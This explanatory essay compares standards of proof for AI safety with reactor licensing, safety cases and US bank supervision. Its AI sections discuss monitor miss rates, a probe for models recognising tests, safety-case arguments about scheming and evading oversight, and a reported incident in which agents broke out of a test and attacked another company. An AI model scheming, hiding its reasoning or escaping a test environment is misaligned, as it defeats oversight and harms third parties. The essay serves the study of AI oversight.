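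Testers can measure some of these numbers. They can plant 300 known acts of sabotage in ordinary work, and if the monitor catches them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on its miss rate for sabotage of that kind. The first number, the rate of attempts, is the hardest to support because it is the rate of a rare failure. An analyst who can't get it from three million representative trials has to ask experts, and their guesses may differ by factors of 100 or more. If the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody can check the final answer against experience either. As with reactors, the tree is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating the total risk. In this example, giving reviewers a better way to check what the monitor missed could reduce the risk almost tenfold, whatever the true rate of attempts.

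### Looking inside the model

Reactor models are trustworthy partly because they are based on physics. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal activity, might one day provide a similar basis for AI.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tested one such tool on six open models. The tool is a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to score how test-like a prompt appears to the model. On questions from a benchmark not used to build or adjust it, the probe at its best layer ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one over 70 percent of the time in every model.

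This was an inaccurate prediction about unseen cases. Choosing the best of many layers exaggerates how well a probe works, just as reporting only the best of 20 outcomes exaggerates how well a drug works. Benchmark questions are also tidier than real conversations, so the probe may have responded partly to style.

The probe was much worse at predicting what models wrote. Its scores correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with how strongly a model's answer suggested that it recognized a test. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no such sign, so there was little to predict, but the probe also couldn't pick out the few exceptions. Pushing a model's internal activity in the direction the probe had identified did make the model mention tests more often. The researchers had therefore found something that influences the behavior but couldn't predict when it would occur, much as an engineer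 might know that heat weakens cladding but not the temperature at which it fails.

### The parts of the reactor standard that AI evidence meets

Section 50.43(e), the NRC's rule for novel designs, requires evidence about each safety feature, how the features interact, and the accident model. For some safeguards, AI developers could provide the first kind of evidence by planting known attacks and counting how many a filter or monitor catches. They can also test the actual system, whereas the engineers at LOFT had to extrapolate from a much smaller reactor. Testing whether safeguards interfere with each other takes more work but requires no new science.

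Developers could also use something like the NRC's prototype option. If 10,000 users each give a model ten tasks a day for 30 days, they produce three million trials. Because these are real tasks, evaluation awareness matters less. The trials could support a one-in-a-million claim for failures that the developer would notice, if later users resemble the early ones. They would provide little evidence about attackers who arrive later or about harms too severe to risk even once.

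The evidence falls short on the accident model. The Jones method comes closest, because it has been checked against unseen queries and its errors are published. But it has underestimated failures on real prompts of a kind developers already know about, and nobody has validated it for an agent that works for days with access to a company's computers. An NRC reviewer would have good reason to reject a computer code with that record as the main support for a safety finding. None of the other candidates predicts how often a particular AI system will fail in a rare and dangerous way.

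An AI developer could lower the reliability required of its model by following the NRC's policy of requiring a backup in case control software fails. Suppose the developer adds an independent safeguard that stops 99 percent of harmful actions. To keep harm below one in a million tasks, the model then needs a failure rate below one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing both rates takes about 30,000 trials of the model and 300 of the safeguard, all without a failure, instead of three million trials of the model alone. Because either bound could be wrong, the combined result has at least 90 percent confidence instead of 95.

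The saving depends on the model and the safeguard failing independently, which tests alone can't establish. Showing directly that they fail together less than once in a million tasks would again take three million trials. The developer has to design for independence, for example by using a hardware limit on which computers an agent can reach instead of a second language model that might share the first one's blind spots. The developer also needs a safe state to fall back on, like a reactor's shutdown. A company can shut off an agent that works on its own servers, but it can't recall dangerous advice that someone has already read, or a model whose weights it has published.

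## Safety cases as a substitute for trials and validated models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer that has neither a decisive trial nor a validated model of its AI's behavior can still write one from evidence such as an uplift trial, a count of test runs without failures, attacks on its filters by paid testers, and biologists' judgments of what a novice would find hard. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument before anyone decides whether to release the system.

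British regulators have used safety cases for decades. Nuclear operators need an adequate safety case to run a plant, and offshore oil companies have needed one since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people.

### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early and influential account of how the method could work for AI. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

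The objectives define "safe enough". Under one illustrative objective, a system poses an unacceptable risk if it has at least a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No developer could show from a system's track record alone that it meets this objective, since that would take about 30 million years without such an event. The developer has to break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and this breakdown is the argument. Each smaller claim then needs its own evidence, such as test results, a mathematical model or expert judgment.

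The scope limits the conclusion to a particular system and set of conditions, such as one version of a model available only through the developer's servers. Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and the developer must write a new case when that year ends. Engineers in other industries likewise keep revising a safety case for as long as the system is in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) brings this practice to the debate about AI.

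In a safety case, the developer must explain why its test results are enough to show that the system is safe, not just report them. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so the developer carries the burden of proof, as it would under drug or reactor law. Showing that it followed its own safety policy is not enough, because the developer must also argue that following the policy keeps the risk acceptable. The NRC, by contrast, presumes this about its own rules.

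### Inability, safeguards and trust

The simplest argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use this argument because developers already test for dangerous abilities, but they also expected it to fail as models improved. Anthropic planned for that in a set of hypothetical sketches from 2024, which assume that tests can no longer rule out a model's ability to cause a catastrophe. By August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that inability arguments were becoming obsolete.

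A developer that can't claim its model is unable to do harm may argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, but it then has to show how much work it takes to get past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hires people to break its safeguards, estimates how much effort they need, and uses the result to calculate how many would-be attackers would give up. The calculation combines the testers' measured hours with a guess about how long attackers would keep trying. Developers can also argue that containment and monitoring would stop a model that tried to do harm on its own.

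The third argument is that people can trust the model's conduct: it could do the harm, but it reliably doesn't. Apollo Research, the testing group that measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's models, is now checking an argument of this kind inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
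2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

An obvious objection to the second claim is that a model may recognize when it is being evaluated. The fourth claim fails if a model can plan without writing its plans down. Barrett and colleagues know of no developer that has given its customers a safety case based on a model's alignment.

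A developer can also rely on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe, an option included in the early classification in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The developer then has to show that those systems are trustworthy, which requires one of the other arguments.

### A small worked example

The main example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a commitment that if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer will make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help. A developer that wants to release a model without such safeguards has to show that the model lacks this capability.

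Suppose it claims that, for the next 12 months, this version of its model cannot give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. It defines meaningful help as raising a novice's chance of success by five percentage points or more. The claim follows if all five of these sub-claims are true.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise of less than five points is not meaningful | Estimates of how many novices would try and how many people they could kill | Far more novices try than the experts assumed | Expert judgment |
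| The model raises completion of harmless stand-in tasks by less than five points | An uplift trial with 600 novices | Some people in the control group secretly used AI | Measurement |
| The model would help no more with the real weapon than with the stand-ins | Specialists compare the two step by step | The real project has an extra step at which the model is unusually helpful | Expert judgment |
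| Real attackers would gain no more from the model than the participants did | Interviews, and studies of past attackers | Attackers keep at it for years and learn to ask better questions | Expert judgment |
| Nothing released during the year will push the rise past five points | Tests with extra tools, and past trends | New software lets the model watch and correct a novice's work | Part measurement, part judgment |

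The developer has to answer each objection in the safety case. The developer could answer the objection about the control group by checking participants' computers. The objection about persistent attackers is harder to answer, because no ethical trial can recruit them.

The third sub-claim is probably not exactly true, since no harmless task matches a weapon in every respect. Barrett and colleagues call such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and ask developers to list them and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. This is a good habit, but in this example only the experts who chose the stand-in tasks could say whether those tasks are close enough.

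Now suppose that the developer is 97.5 percent sure of the trial result and 90 percent sure of each of the other four sub-claims. If its doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.975 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.64.

The model could still be harmless if one of the sub-claims is false, so the developer should be at least 64 percent confident in its conclusion. A flawless trial would cost millions of dollars and raise this figure only to 66 percent, because nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from the expert judgments around it. The developer would do better to spend its next million finding out how closely the stand-in tasks resemble the real work.

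### From sketches to company practice

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought developers could write safety cases with existing techniques and should start, because writing them was the best way to improve the method. But they warned decision-makers not to rely on the results until the method was more robust.

Google DeepMind followed in 2025 with a worked argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. It tested whether models could reason about their own situation and evade oversight, and argued that a model that failed those tests was very unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett and colleagues think this was arguably not an inability case, because it also depended on controls around the model. This matters because an argument that depends on controls fails if someone switches them off.

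They then used the DeepMind case in their own trial. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write the code for robots that work beside people. The company can't inspect how the agent was trained, so its own safety case has to include one from the agent's developer. Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers do not currently provide these. They also found objections about timing. For example, the model might become more capable while the safety case was still in force, and switching the agent off would not remove its code from robots that had already shipped.

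OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce safety cases, a form of structured safety documentation, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI behaves in new ways at each level of capability.

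The guidelines cover technical safeguards, the management of training runs and the investigation of incidents. Developers should set limits on how often a model may recognize tests, and block a training run that exceeds them. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise its plans. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

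Several senior leaders would review the safety case for each training run, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese site DoNews. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

Most of these are descriptions of good practice. Under Buhl and colleagues' definition, they become a safety case only when the developer also argues that following them keeps the risk below a stated level. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, but similarly doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would be an improvement, because stopped attempts are evidence about the model's conduct as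 well as about the safeguard.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, a weaker role than a veto.

### Nimrod and the case against safety cases

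In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems, the contractor, had presented the work as finished while about 40 percent of the hazards were still open, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, had endorsed it without checking it properly.

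The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees confirmation bias as an inherent weakness of safety cases. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking once they have enough to complete the document. AI developers make a version of the Nimrod assumption when they assume that a new model must be safe because the last one caused no disaster.

Defenders reply that authors can write down the objections to each sub-claim, as in the table above, and that different people can write, review and attack the case. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. He recommended shorter documents, written by the people who operate the equipment, and a new name, "risk cases". These remedies are sensible, but the quality of a list of objections depends on the people who compile it. The people who wrote the Nimrod case missed the most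 serious objection to it, although they could have found it.

A newer worry is that developers will have AI write the safety case, which could then look coherent even if nobody at the company understands it. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker show she can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests of these skills but have not yet tried them on anyone.

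Confidence figures can also mislead. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticizes AI companies for setting numerical risk thresholds without a rigorous justification. In the weapon example, the 64 percent was calculated from experts' guesses of 90 percent. If they had guessed 80 percent instead, the result would have been 40 percent. The best reply is that guesses do less harm when they are published, because a reviewer can change one and see how the conclusion changes. This is a reason to publish the range from 40 to 64 percent rather than 64 percent alone.

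The hardest objection to answer is that the company that writes a safety case also judges it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that nobody was monitoring such tests properly, according to New York Times reporting in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could be released on time. A spokesman said that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and recognizes that it needs to move faster. The vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines would make such warnings more likely to be acted on, but everyone who holds a veto works for the company and shares its deadlines.

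Outside reviewers are the usual remedy. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will have four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The arrangement is still much better than a review by colleagues, provided the assessors check more than QinetiQ did.

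Nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Format or standard of proof

The safety case in the weapon example can pass or fail depending on the standard of proof. If the reviewer applies a preponderance standard, 64 percent is enough. If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the required probability is 99 percent, and the developer would have to be about 99.8 percent sure of each of the five sub-claims, which is more certainty than expert judgment about what attackers will do next year can provide.

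A safety case is a format for presenting evidence, and it still needs a standard of proof. It places the burden of proof on the developer and requires the developer to choose a precise claim. Buhl and colleagues consider how high the standard should be an unsolved problem, and one that must be agreed on for reviewers to be consistent.

The law would also have to specify what counts as evidence. A reviewer applying the drug rule for effectiveness would accept the uplift trial but not the experts' opinions. One applying the NRC's rule for new kinds of reactor would want data to support those opinions.

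Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments should play. A safety case would be a natural way to present such proof. But if companies themselves decide how much proof is adequate, the one with the lowest standard will be able to pass each limit first.

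## What safety and soundness requires of a bank

Before a bank can open in the United States, its founders need a charter and nearly always deposit insurance. To get them, they must show regulators that they have enough capital, capable managers and a workable business plan. Once the bank is open, the burden of proof moves to its supervisor, so the bank doesn't have to prove that each new loan or investment is safe.

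Supervisors can meet this burden because the law lets them collect the evidence themselves. Examiners may go through a bank's records without first suspecting a problem, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) generally examines the smaller banks it supervises every 12 or 18 months, as it notes in the Federal Register. Some rules also don't require proof of bad conduct. For example, if a bank's tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, its supervisor must normally close it or take control of it within 90 days.

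Stopping a working bank also does more damage than refusing to let one open. Borrowers may lose their credit, and news of the order can frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. The benefit lost by stopping a safe enterprise, *B* in the formula for the required strength of proof, is therefore larger for an open bank, which lowers the probability of safety at which it should be allowed to continue.

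### From examination to order

Suppose examiners find that a bank has put most of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The supervisor can respond in several ways, and most of the more binding responses require it to show more.

| Response | What the supervisor must show | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness in policies, practices, condition or operations | Nothing |
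| Matter requiring attention | Imprudence that has done material harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a violation of banking law | Correct the problem |
| Cease-and-desist order | An unsafe or unsound practice, by a preponderance of the evidence | Obey once the order takes effect |
| Temporary order | A practice likely to weaken the bank or hurt depositors before the case ends | Obey at once |

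A matter requiring attention is a formal criticism that an examiner sends to a bank's board of directors. The examiner can issue one without a hearing but must base it on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and share that basis with the bank, according to *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A bank that disagrees can appeal within the agency. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports that the OCC has also released, for the first time, the manual its examiners follow on these criticisms.

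A bank's failure to correct the problem is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To force the bank to act, the supervisor must prove that the original practice meets the higher test, or find another legal ground, such as a violation of law.

In a cease-and-desist case, an administrative judge hears the evidence and recommends a decision, but the agency that brought the charges makes the final one. The bank can then appeal to a federal appeals court, which decides questions of law for itself and reviews the agency's findings of fact for substantial evidence. A bank that receives a temporary order has ten days to ask a federal district court to block it. An unsafe or unsound practice can also lead to fines if the bank acted recklessly, or to the loss of its deposit insurance, which few banks could survive.

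Most banks consent to an order instead of contesting the charges, so judges have had relatively few chances to decide what "unsafe or unsound" means. They have given different answers.

### The Horne definition in the courts

Congress did not define "unsafe or unsound practice" when it created the power to issue these orders in 1966. Members of both chambers read into the record a definition by John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then supervised savings and loan associations. Horne described such a practice as any action or inaction "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the agencies that ran the insurance funds.

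This standard is easy for a supervisor to meet. The consequences need only be possible, and an abnormal risk counts as a consequence even if no loss follows. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025), the proposal for the current rule, surveys court decisions and finds that some judges applied Horne's wording as it stood while others required more.

In Gulf Federal v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board (1981), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit called the definition authoritative but read it narrowly. The Board had accused a Louisiana savings association of charging borrowers more interest than their contracts allowed, and argued that the public might lose confidence in the association. The court replied that this reasoning would lead to "open-ended supervision". It required an unsafe or unsound practice to have a "reasonably direct effect" on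 the institution's financial soundness.

The same court relied on the prudence half of the definition in MCorp v. Board of Governors (1990). The Federal Reserve wanted a Texas holding company to put its own money into its failing banks. The court held that generally accepted standards of prudent operation did not require a company to give its assets to a troubled subsidiary. The decision is weak authority because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the lower courts should not have heard the challenge while the Federal Reserve's own proceeding was still under way.

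Later courts disagreed about how much harm a practice must threaten. In Johnson v. OTS (1996), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., referred to practices that "threaten the financial integrity" of an institution. In Michael v. FDIC (2012), which concerned bankers the FDIC had barred from the industry, the Seventh Circuit looked for "abnormal risk of financial loss or damage". In 2018 the Washington court used a looser phrase, "reasonably foreseeable undue risk".

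The difference in wording could decide a case. Suppose a bank with $100 million in capital lends $4 million to a friend of its president without checking whether he can repay. The loan creates an abnormal risk of loss, so it would probably fail the test in Michael. But a total loss would cost the bank only 4 percent of its capital, which hardly threatens its financial integrity, so the loan might pass the test in Johnson.

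### The rule of 2026

The OCC and the FDIC have replaced these tests with a single definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" for the banks they supervise. It has been in force since November 2, 2026, and is the first definition of the phrase in any regulation, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs*. The supervisor must show that a practice is imprudent. It must also show that the practice has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, is likely either to cause such harm or to "present a material risk of loss" to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails.

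The agencies took the imprudence requirement from Horne. It protects a bank that takes a sensible risk and loses. For example, a bank might lend carefully to families in a town with one large factory. If the factory closes, the losses may be severe, but they don't prove that the lending was unsafe. Two commenters asked the agencies to drop the requirement. The agencies refused because banks would then be strictly liable for taking any risk that was likely to cause material harm.

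Other commenters wanted a published list of prudent standards, or a presumption of prudence for banks that met certain conditions. The agencies declined both requests and left the matter to examiners' judgment. A bank need not follow best practice to be prudent, but it cannot defend a practice only by showing that many other banks do the same. Some commenters also asked about novel activities, but the agencies gave no separate answer. "Generally accepted standards" are hard to identify for something banks have only just begun to do.

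**Material harm.** Harm means financial losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. A bad reputation does not count unless it affects the bank's finances. A weakness in computer security can count, for instance if the bank runs outdated software that criminals commonly exploit. The agencies would then consider how likely and severe the financial damage is, and whether other controls reduce it.

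The rule sets no dollar figure or percentage for "material". The threshold falls as a bank becomes larger, more complex or otherwise riskier, so a projected loss of 3 percent of capital might be material at one of the largest banks but not at a small one. Some commenters found this backward, since a small bank may be less able to absorb the loss, but the agencies wanted to expect more of banks with riskier operations.

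**Systemic risk.** Suppose a bank makes reckless mortgages and sells them all to pension funds. If the funds cannot return them, the bank may stay profitable while its customers' savings disappear. One commenter warned of this kind of problem, in which a large bank could cause or spread harm without suffering much of it. The agencies answered that systemic risk is separate from safety and soundness, and that the financial system will be stronger if each bank deals with its own largest risks.

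That is a fair description of banks that keep the loans they make, but it doesn't answer the commenter. Under the rule, *L* in the formula includes the bank's losses and the insurance fund's but excludes most losses to everyone else. Harm to consumers likewise counts only if it also makes the bank unsound or involves a violation of law.

The proposal would have applied the same definition to bank officers and other individuals. The agencies dropped this idea because one loan officer can rarely do material harm to a giant bank. Under the proposal, an officer could have made reckless loans at a giant bank without consequence, then moved to a small bank and done it again. Cases against individuals therefore remain under the older standards, which is one reason Johnson and Michael still matter.

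The Federal Reserve, which supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, did not join the rule. It has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Guidance is easier to change than a regulation, so a future Federal Reserve Board could depart from those standards more quickly than the OCC or the FDIC could.

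### The lower bar for examiners' criticisms

For a matter requiring attention, the examiner must also find imprudence, but the required probability of future harm is lower. It is enough that the practice "could reasonably be expected to" do material harm, or create a material risk for the insurance fund, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. In the example of the bank with long-term bonds, an examiner could ask what would happen if interest rates rose by three points, even if she thought they were more likely to stay the same.

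The agencies can also criticize a bank for an actual violation of a banking law without forecasting financial harm. They intend to do this only for substantive violations, such as repeated violations, those that cost customers more than a minimal amount, or self-dealing by insiders.

A lesser violation brings no formal criticism, but the agencies may still require the bank to correct it. If a weakness breaks no banking law and falls short of the test for a criticism, examiners can treat it only as a supervisory observation. They may turn an observation into a formal criticism only if something about the bank or its surroundings has changed, even if the bank has ignored the observation for years. The FDIC is reviewing its outstanding criticisms from before the rule and will either convert them to the new form or close them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

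Commenters who opposed the rule objected that weak policies and poor record-keeping often give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies rejected this objection, saying that the commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match supervisors' experience, but they published no data on that experience. They could have settled the question by comparing examiners' past criticisms with banks' later losses, since they hold records of both.

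### "Likely", without a percentage or a date

The agencies set no numerical threshold because they decided that nobody can state the probability of a future event precisely enough to justify one. For the same reason, they refused to write a burden of proof for examiners into the rule or to make examiners quantify their findings, which they said would give "a false sense of precision". "Likely" harm must be more than speculative or merely possible, but the agencies did not equate it with a probability above 50 percent.

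They also refused to specify a period within which the harm must be likely. They said the right period depends on the facts, including how certain the projected conditions are and how large the harm would be.

The rule's lack of a time period may matter more than its lack of a percentage. Suppose a practice has a 5 percent chance each year of crippling a bank. Harm is unlikely in any one year, but if the chance stays the same, the probability over 14 years is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Because the rule concerns what will happen if the practice continues, without specifying for how long, two examiners could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether harm is likely. The agencies could have left the period open but required each examiner to state the one she used, so that the bank would at least know what claim it had to answer.

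### Silicon Valley Bank

Some commenters objected that a test of "likely" harm overlooks disasters that are improbable but very costly. Others said that by the time harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. The agencies answered both objections mainly by pointing to the lower bar for matters requiring attention, using Silicon Valley Bank as an example.

The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds while interest rates were close to zero. Rates rose sharply in 2022, the bonds lost value, and worried depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. The bank failed the next day. The agencies say an examiner could have considered a considerable rise in rates reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, and could have issued a formal criticism before the bank's condition deteriorated. They stress that an event can be reasonably foreseeable without being the most likely one.

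This is easier to say in hindsight. In December 2021, the median forecast of Federal Reserve officials was that their policy rate would be 0.9 percent at the end of 2022. It ended that year above 4 percent. Under a rule meant to prevent criticisms based on "speculative concerns", an examiner who wanted to act in January 2022 would have had to treat an outcome far outside the official forecast as foreseeable. The danger was easier to see by the summer, but the bank already owned the bonds.

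The example also does not show that early criticism would have been enough. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, found in its own review that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Supervisors had already criticized the bank, but it had not changed its conduct. To compel a change under the new definition, they would have needed to prove an unsafe or unsound practice, so the objection to "likely" would have applied again.

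The agencies could have given a better answer by pointing to the words about the insurance fund, which require only that a practice be likely to present a material *risk* of loss to the fund. Suppose a bank has arranged no way to borrow in an emergency, and this raises its chance of failing in a given year from 0.5 percent to 3 percent. Failure is still unlikely, but the added risk is already present. The agencies say they meant to include practices that materially increase the probability of a costly failure, and give inadequate emergency funding as an example. On this reading, which no court has yet tested, the rule can cover some improbable disasters. It would still not cover those whose costs fall on people other than the bank and the fund.

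The OCC concedes that a narrower standard for criticisms could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure. It considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the largest financial risks. It also expects banks to save more than $100 million a year. But the FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. One extra failure of that size every 200 years would cancel savings of $100 million a year. The OCC did not estimate how the rule would change the chance of a failure, so it can't conclude from its figures that the benefits exceed the costs.

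The dispute has since extended to attacks that use AI. In October 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to withdraw their new limits on examiners. She warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her concern applies most strongly to attacks that are unlikely at any one bank but could be ruinous, because an examiner may struggle to show that such an attack is likely or even reasonably to be expected.

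### Checking the bank's models

An examiner needs a calculation to show that higher interest rates would ruin a bank, and usually starts with the bank's own calculation. Large banks use models to estimate how many borrowers will default, how quickly depositors will leave and how much a portfolio could lose in a day. If a model is wrong, the bank can take large risks that its reports understate.

Banks therefore validate their models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, divides validation into assessing the model's design and comparing its results with what later happened. It also recommends monitoring the model for as long as the bank uses it. Validators of a deposit model would ask why it assumes that customers will stay when other banks offer higher rates. They would compare its past forecasts with actual withdrawals,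 then watch for changes, such as a new phone app that lets customers move money in seconds.

The people who check the model should provide "effective challenge", which requires the expertise to find errors, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to have them corrected. A junior analyst whose boss built the model might have only the expertise. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it needs the model urgently, it can use it before validation, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

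Silicon Valley Bank shows why independence matters. In 2022 its model indicated that it had exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. A validator with real authority might have insisted on evidence for the new assumptions.

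This work is harder when a model comes from an outside supplier, who might not reveal its code, data or methods. Under the guidance, the bank is still expected to understand how the model works and to compare its results with real outcomes.

### Backtesting

Backtesting compares a model's past forecasts with actual outcomes. It works well for trading losses because a bank gets a new result every day.

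Suppose a model says each evening that there is a 99 percent chance that tomorrow's loss will be below a stated amount, such as $10 million. If the model is correct, losses should exceed the stated amount on 1 percent of days, or about 2.5 times in a year of 250 trading days. A bank that sees five such days has reason to worry, but it may only have been unlucky. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* of them is

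C(250, *k*) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities for zero to four days gives about 89 percent. A correct model therefore has about an 11 percent chance of five or more.

| True chance of exceeding the stated loss each day | Expected days in 250 | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is correct) | 2.5 | 11% |
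| 2% | 5 | 56% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 87% |

A supervisor that rejected every model with five or more such days would reject about one in nine correct models and accept 44 percent of models that understate the frequency of large losses by half. A higher cutoff would reject fewer correct models but accept more incorrect ones.

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, addressed this in 1996 by making the consequences gradual. With up to four such days, a bank's capital requirement stayed the same. With five to nine, it normally rose in steps, and with ten or more, supervisors presumed that the model was faulty. A correct model has less than one chance in 1,000 of reaching ten. Because a borderline result led to a larger safety margin instead of a ban, wrongly doubting a good model did limited damage.

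More data also help. Over 1,000 days, a cutoff of 16 would reject only about 5 percent of correct models and catch about 85 percent of models with a true rate of 2 percent. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which the markets and the model may change.

The calculation assumes that bad days are independent, but in a financial crisis they tend to cluster. Five large losses spread over a year and five in one week give the same count, but the second pattern suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent. The count also ignores how large each loss is. A loss of $11 million and a loss of $500 million each count once against a limit of $10 million, although only the second might destroy the bank.

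Backtesting is much weaker for rare events. Some credit models estimate a loss that a bank should exceed in only one year out of 1,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without such a loss to confirm the estimate with 95 percent confidence. Bankers can check a model's forecasts of ordinary defaults against experience, but they have to rely on its assumptions for losses this rare. The current guidance recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes but sets no pass mark.

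### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

For 15 years, the main American text on these methods was the guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, and a Federal Reserve letter lists it as superseded. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew an examiners' handbook and older guidance on credit-scoring models.

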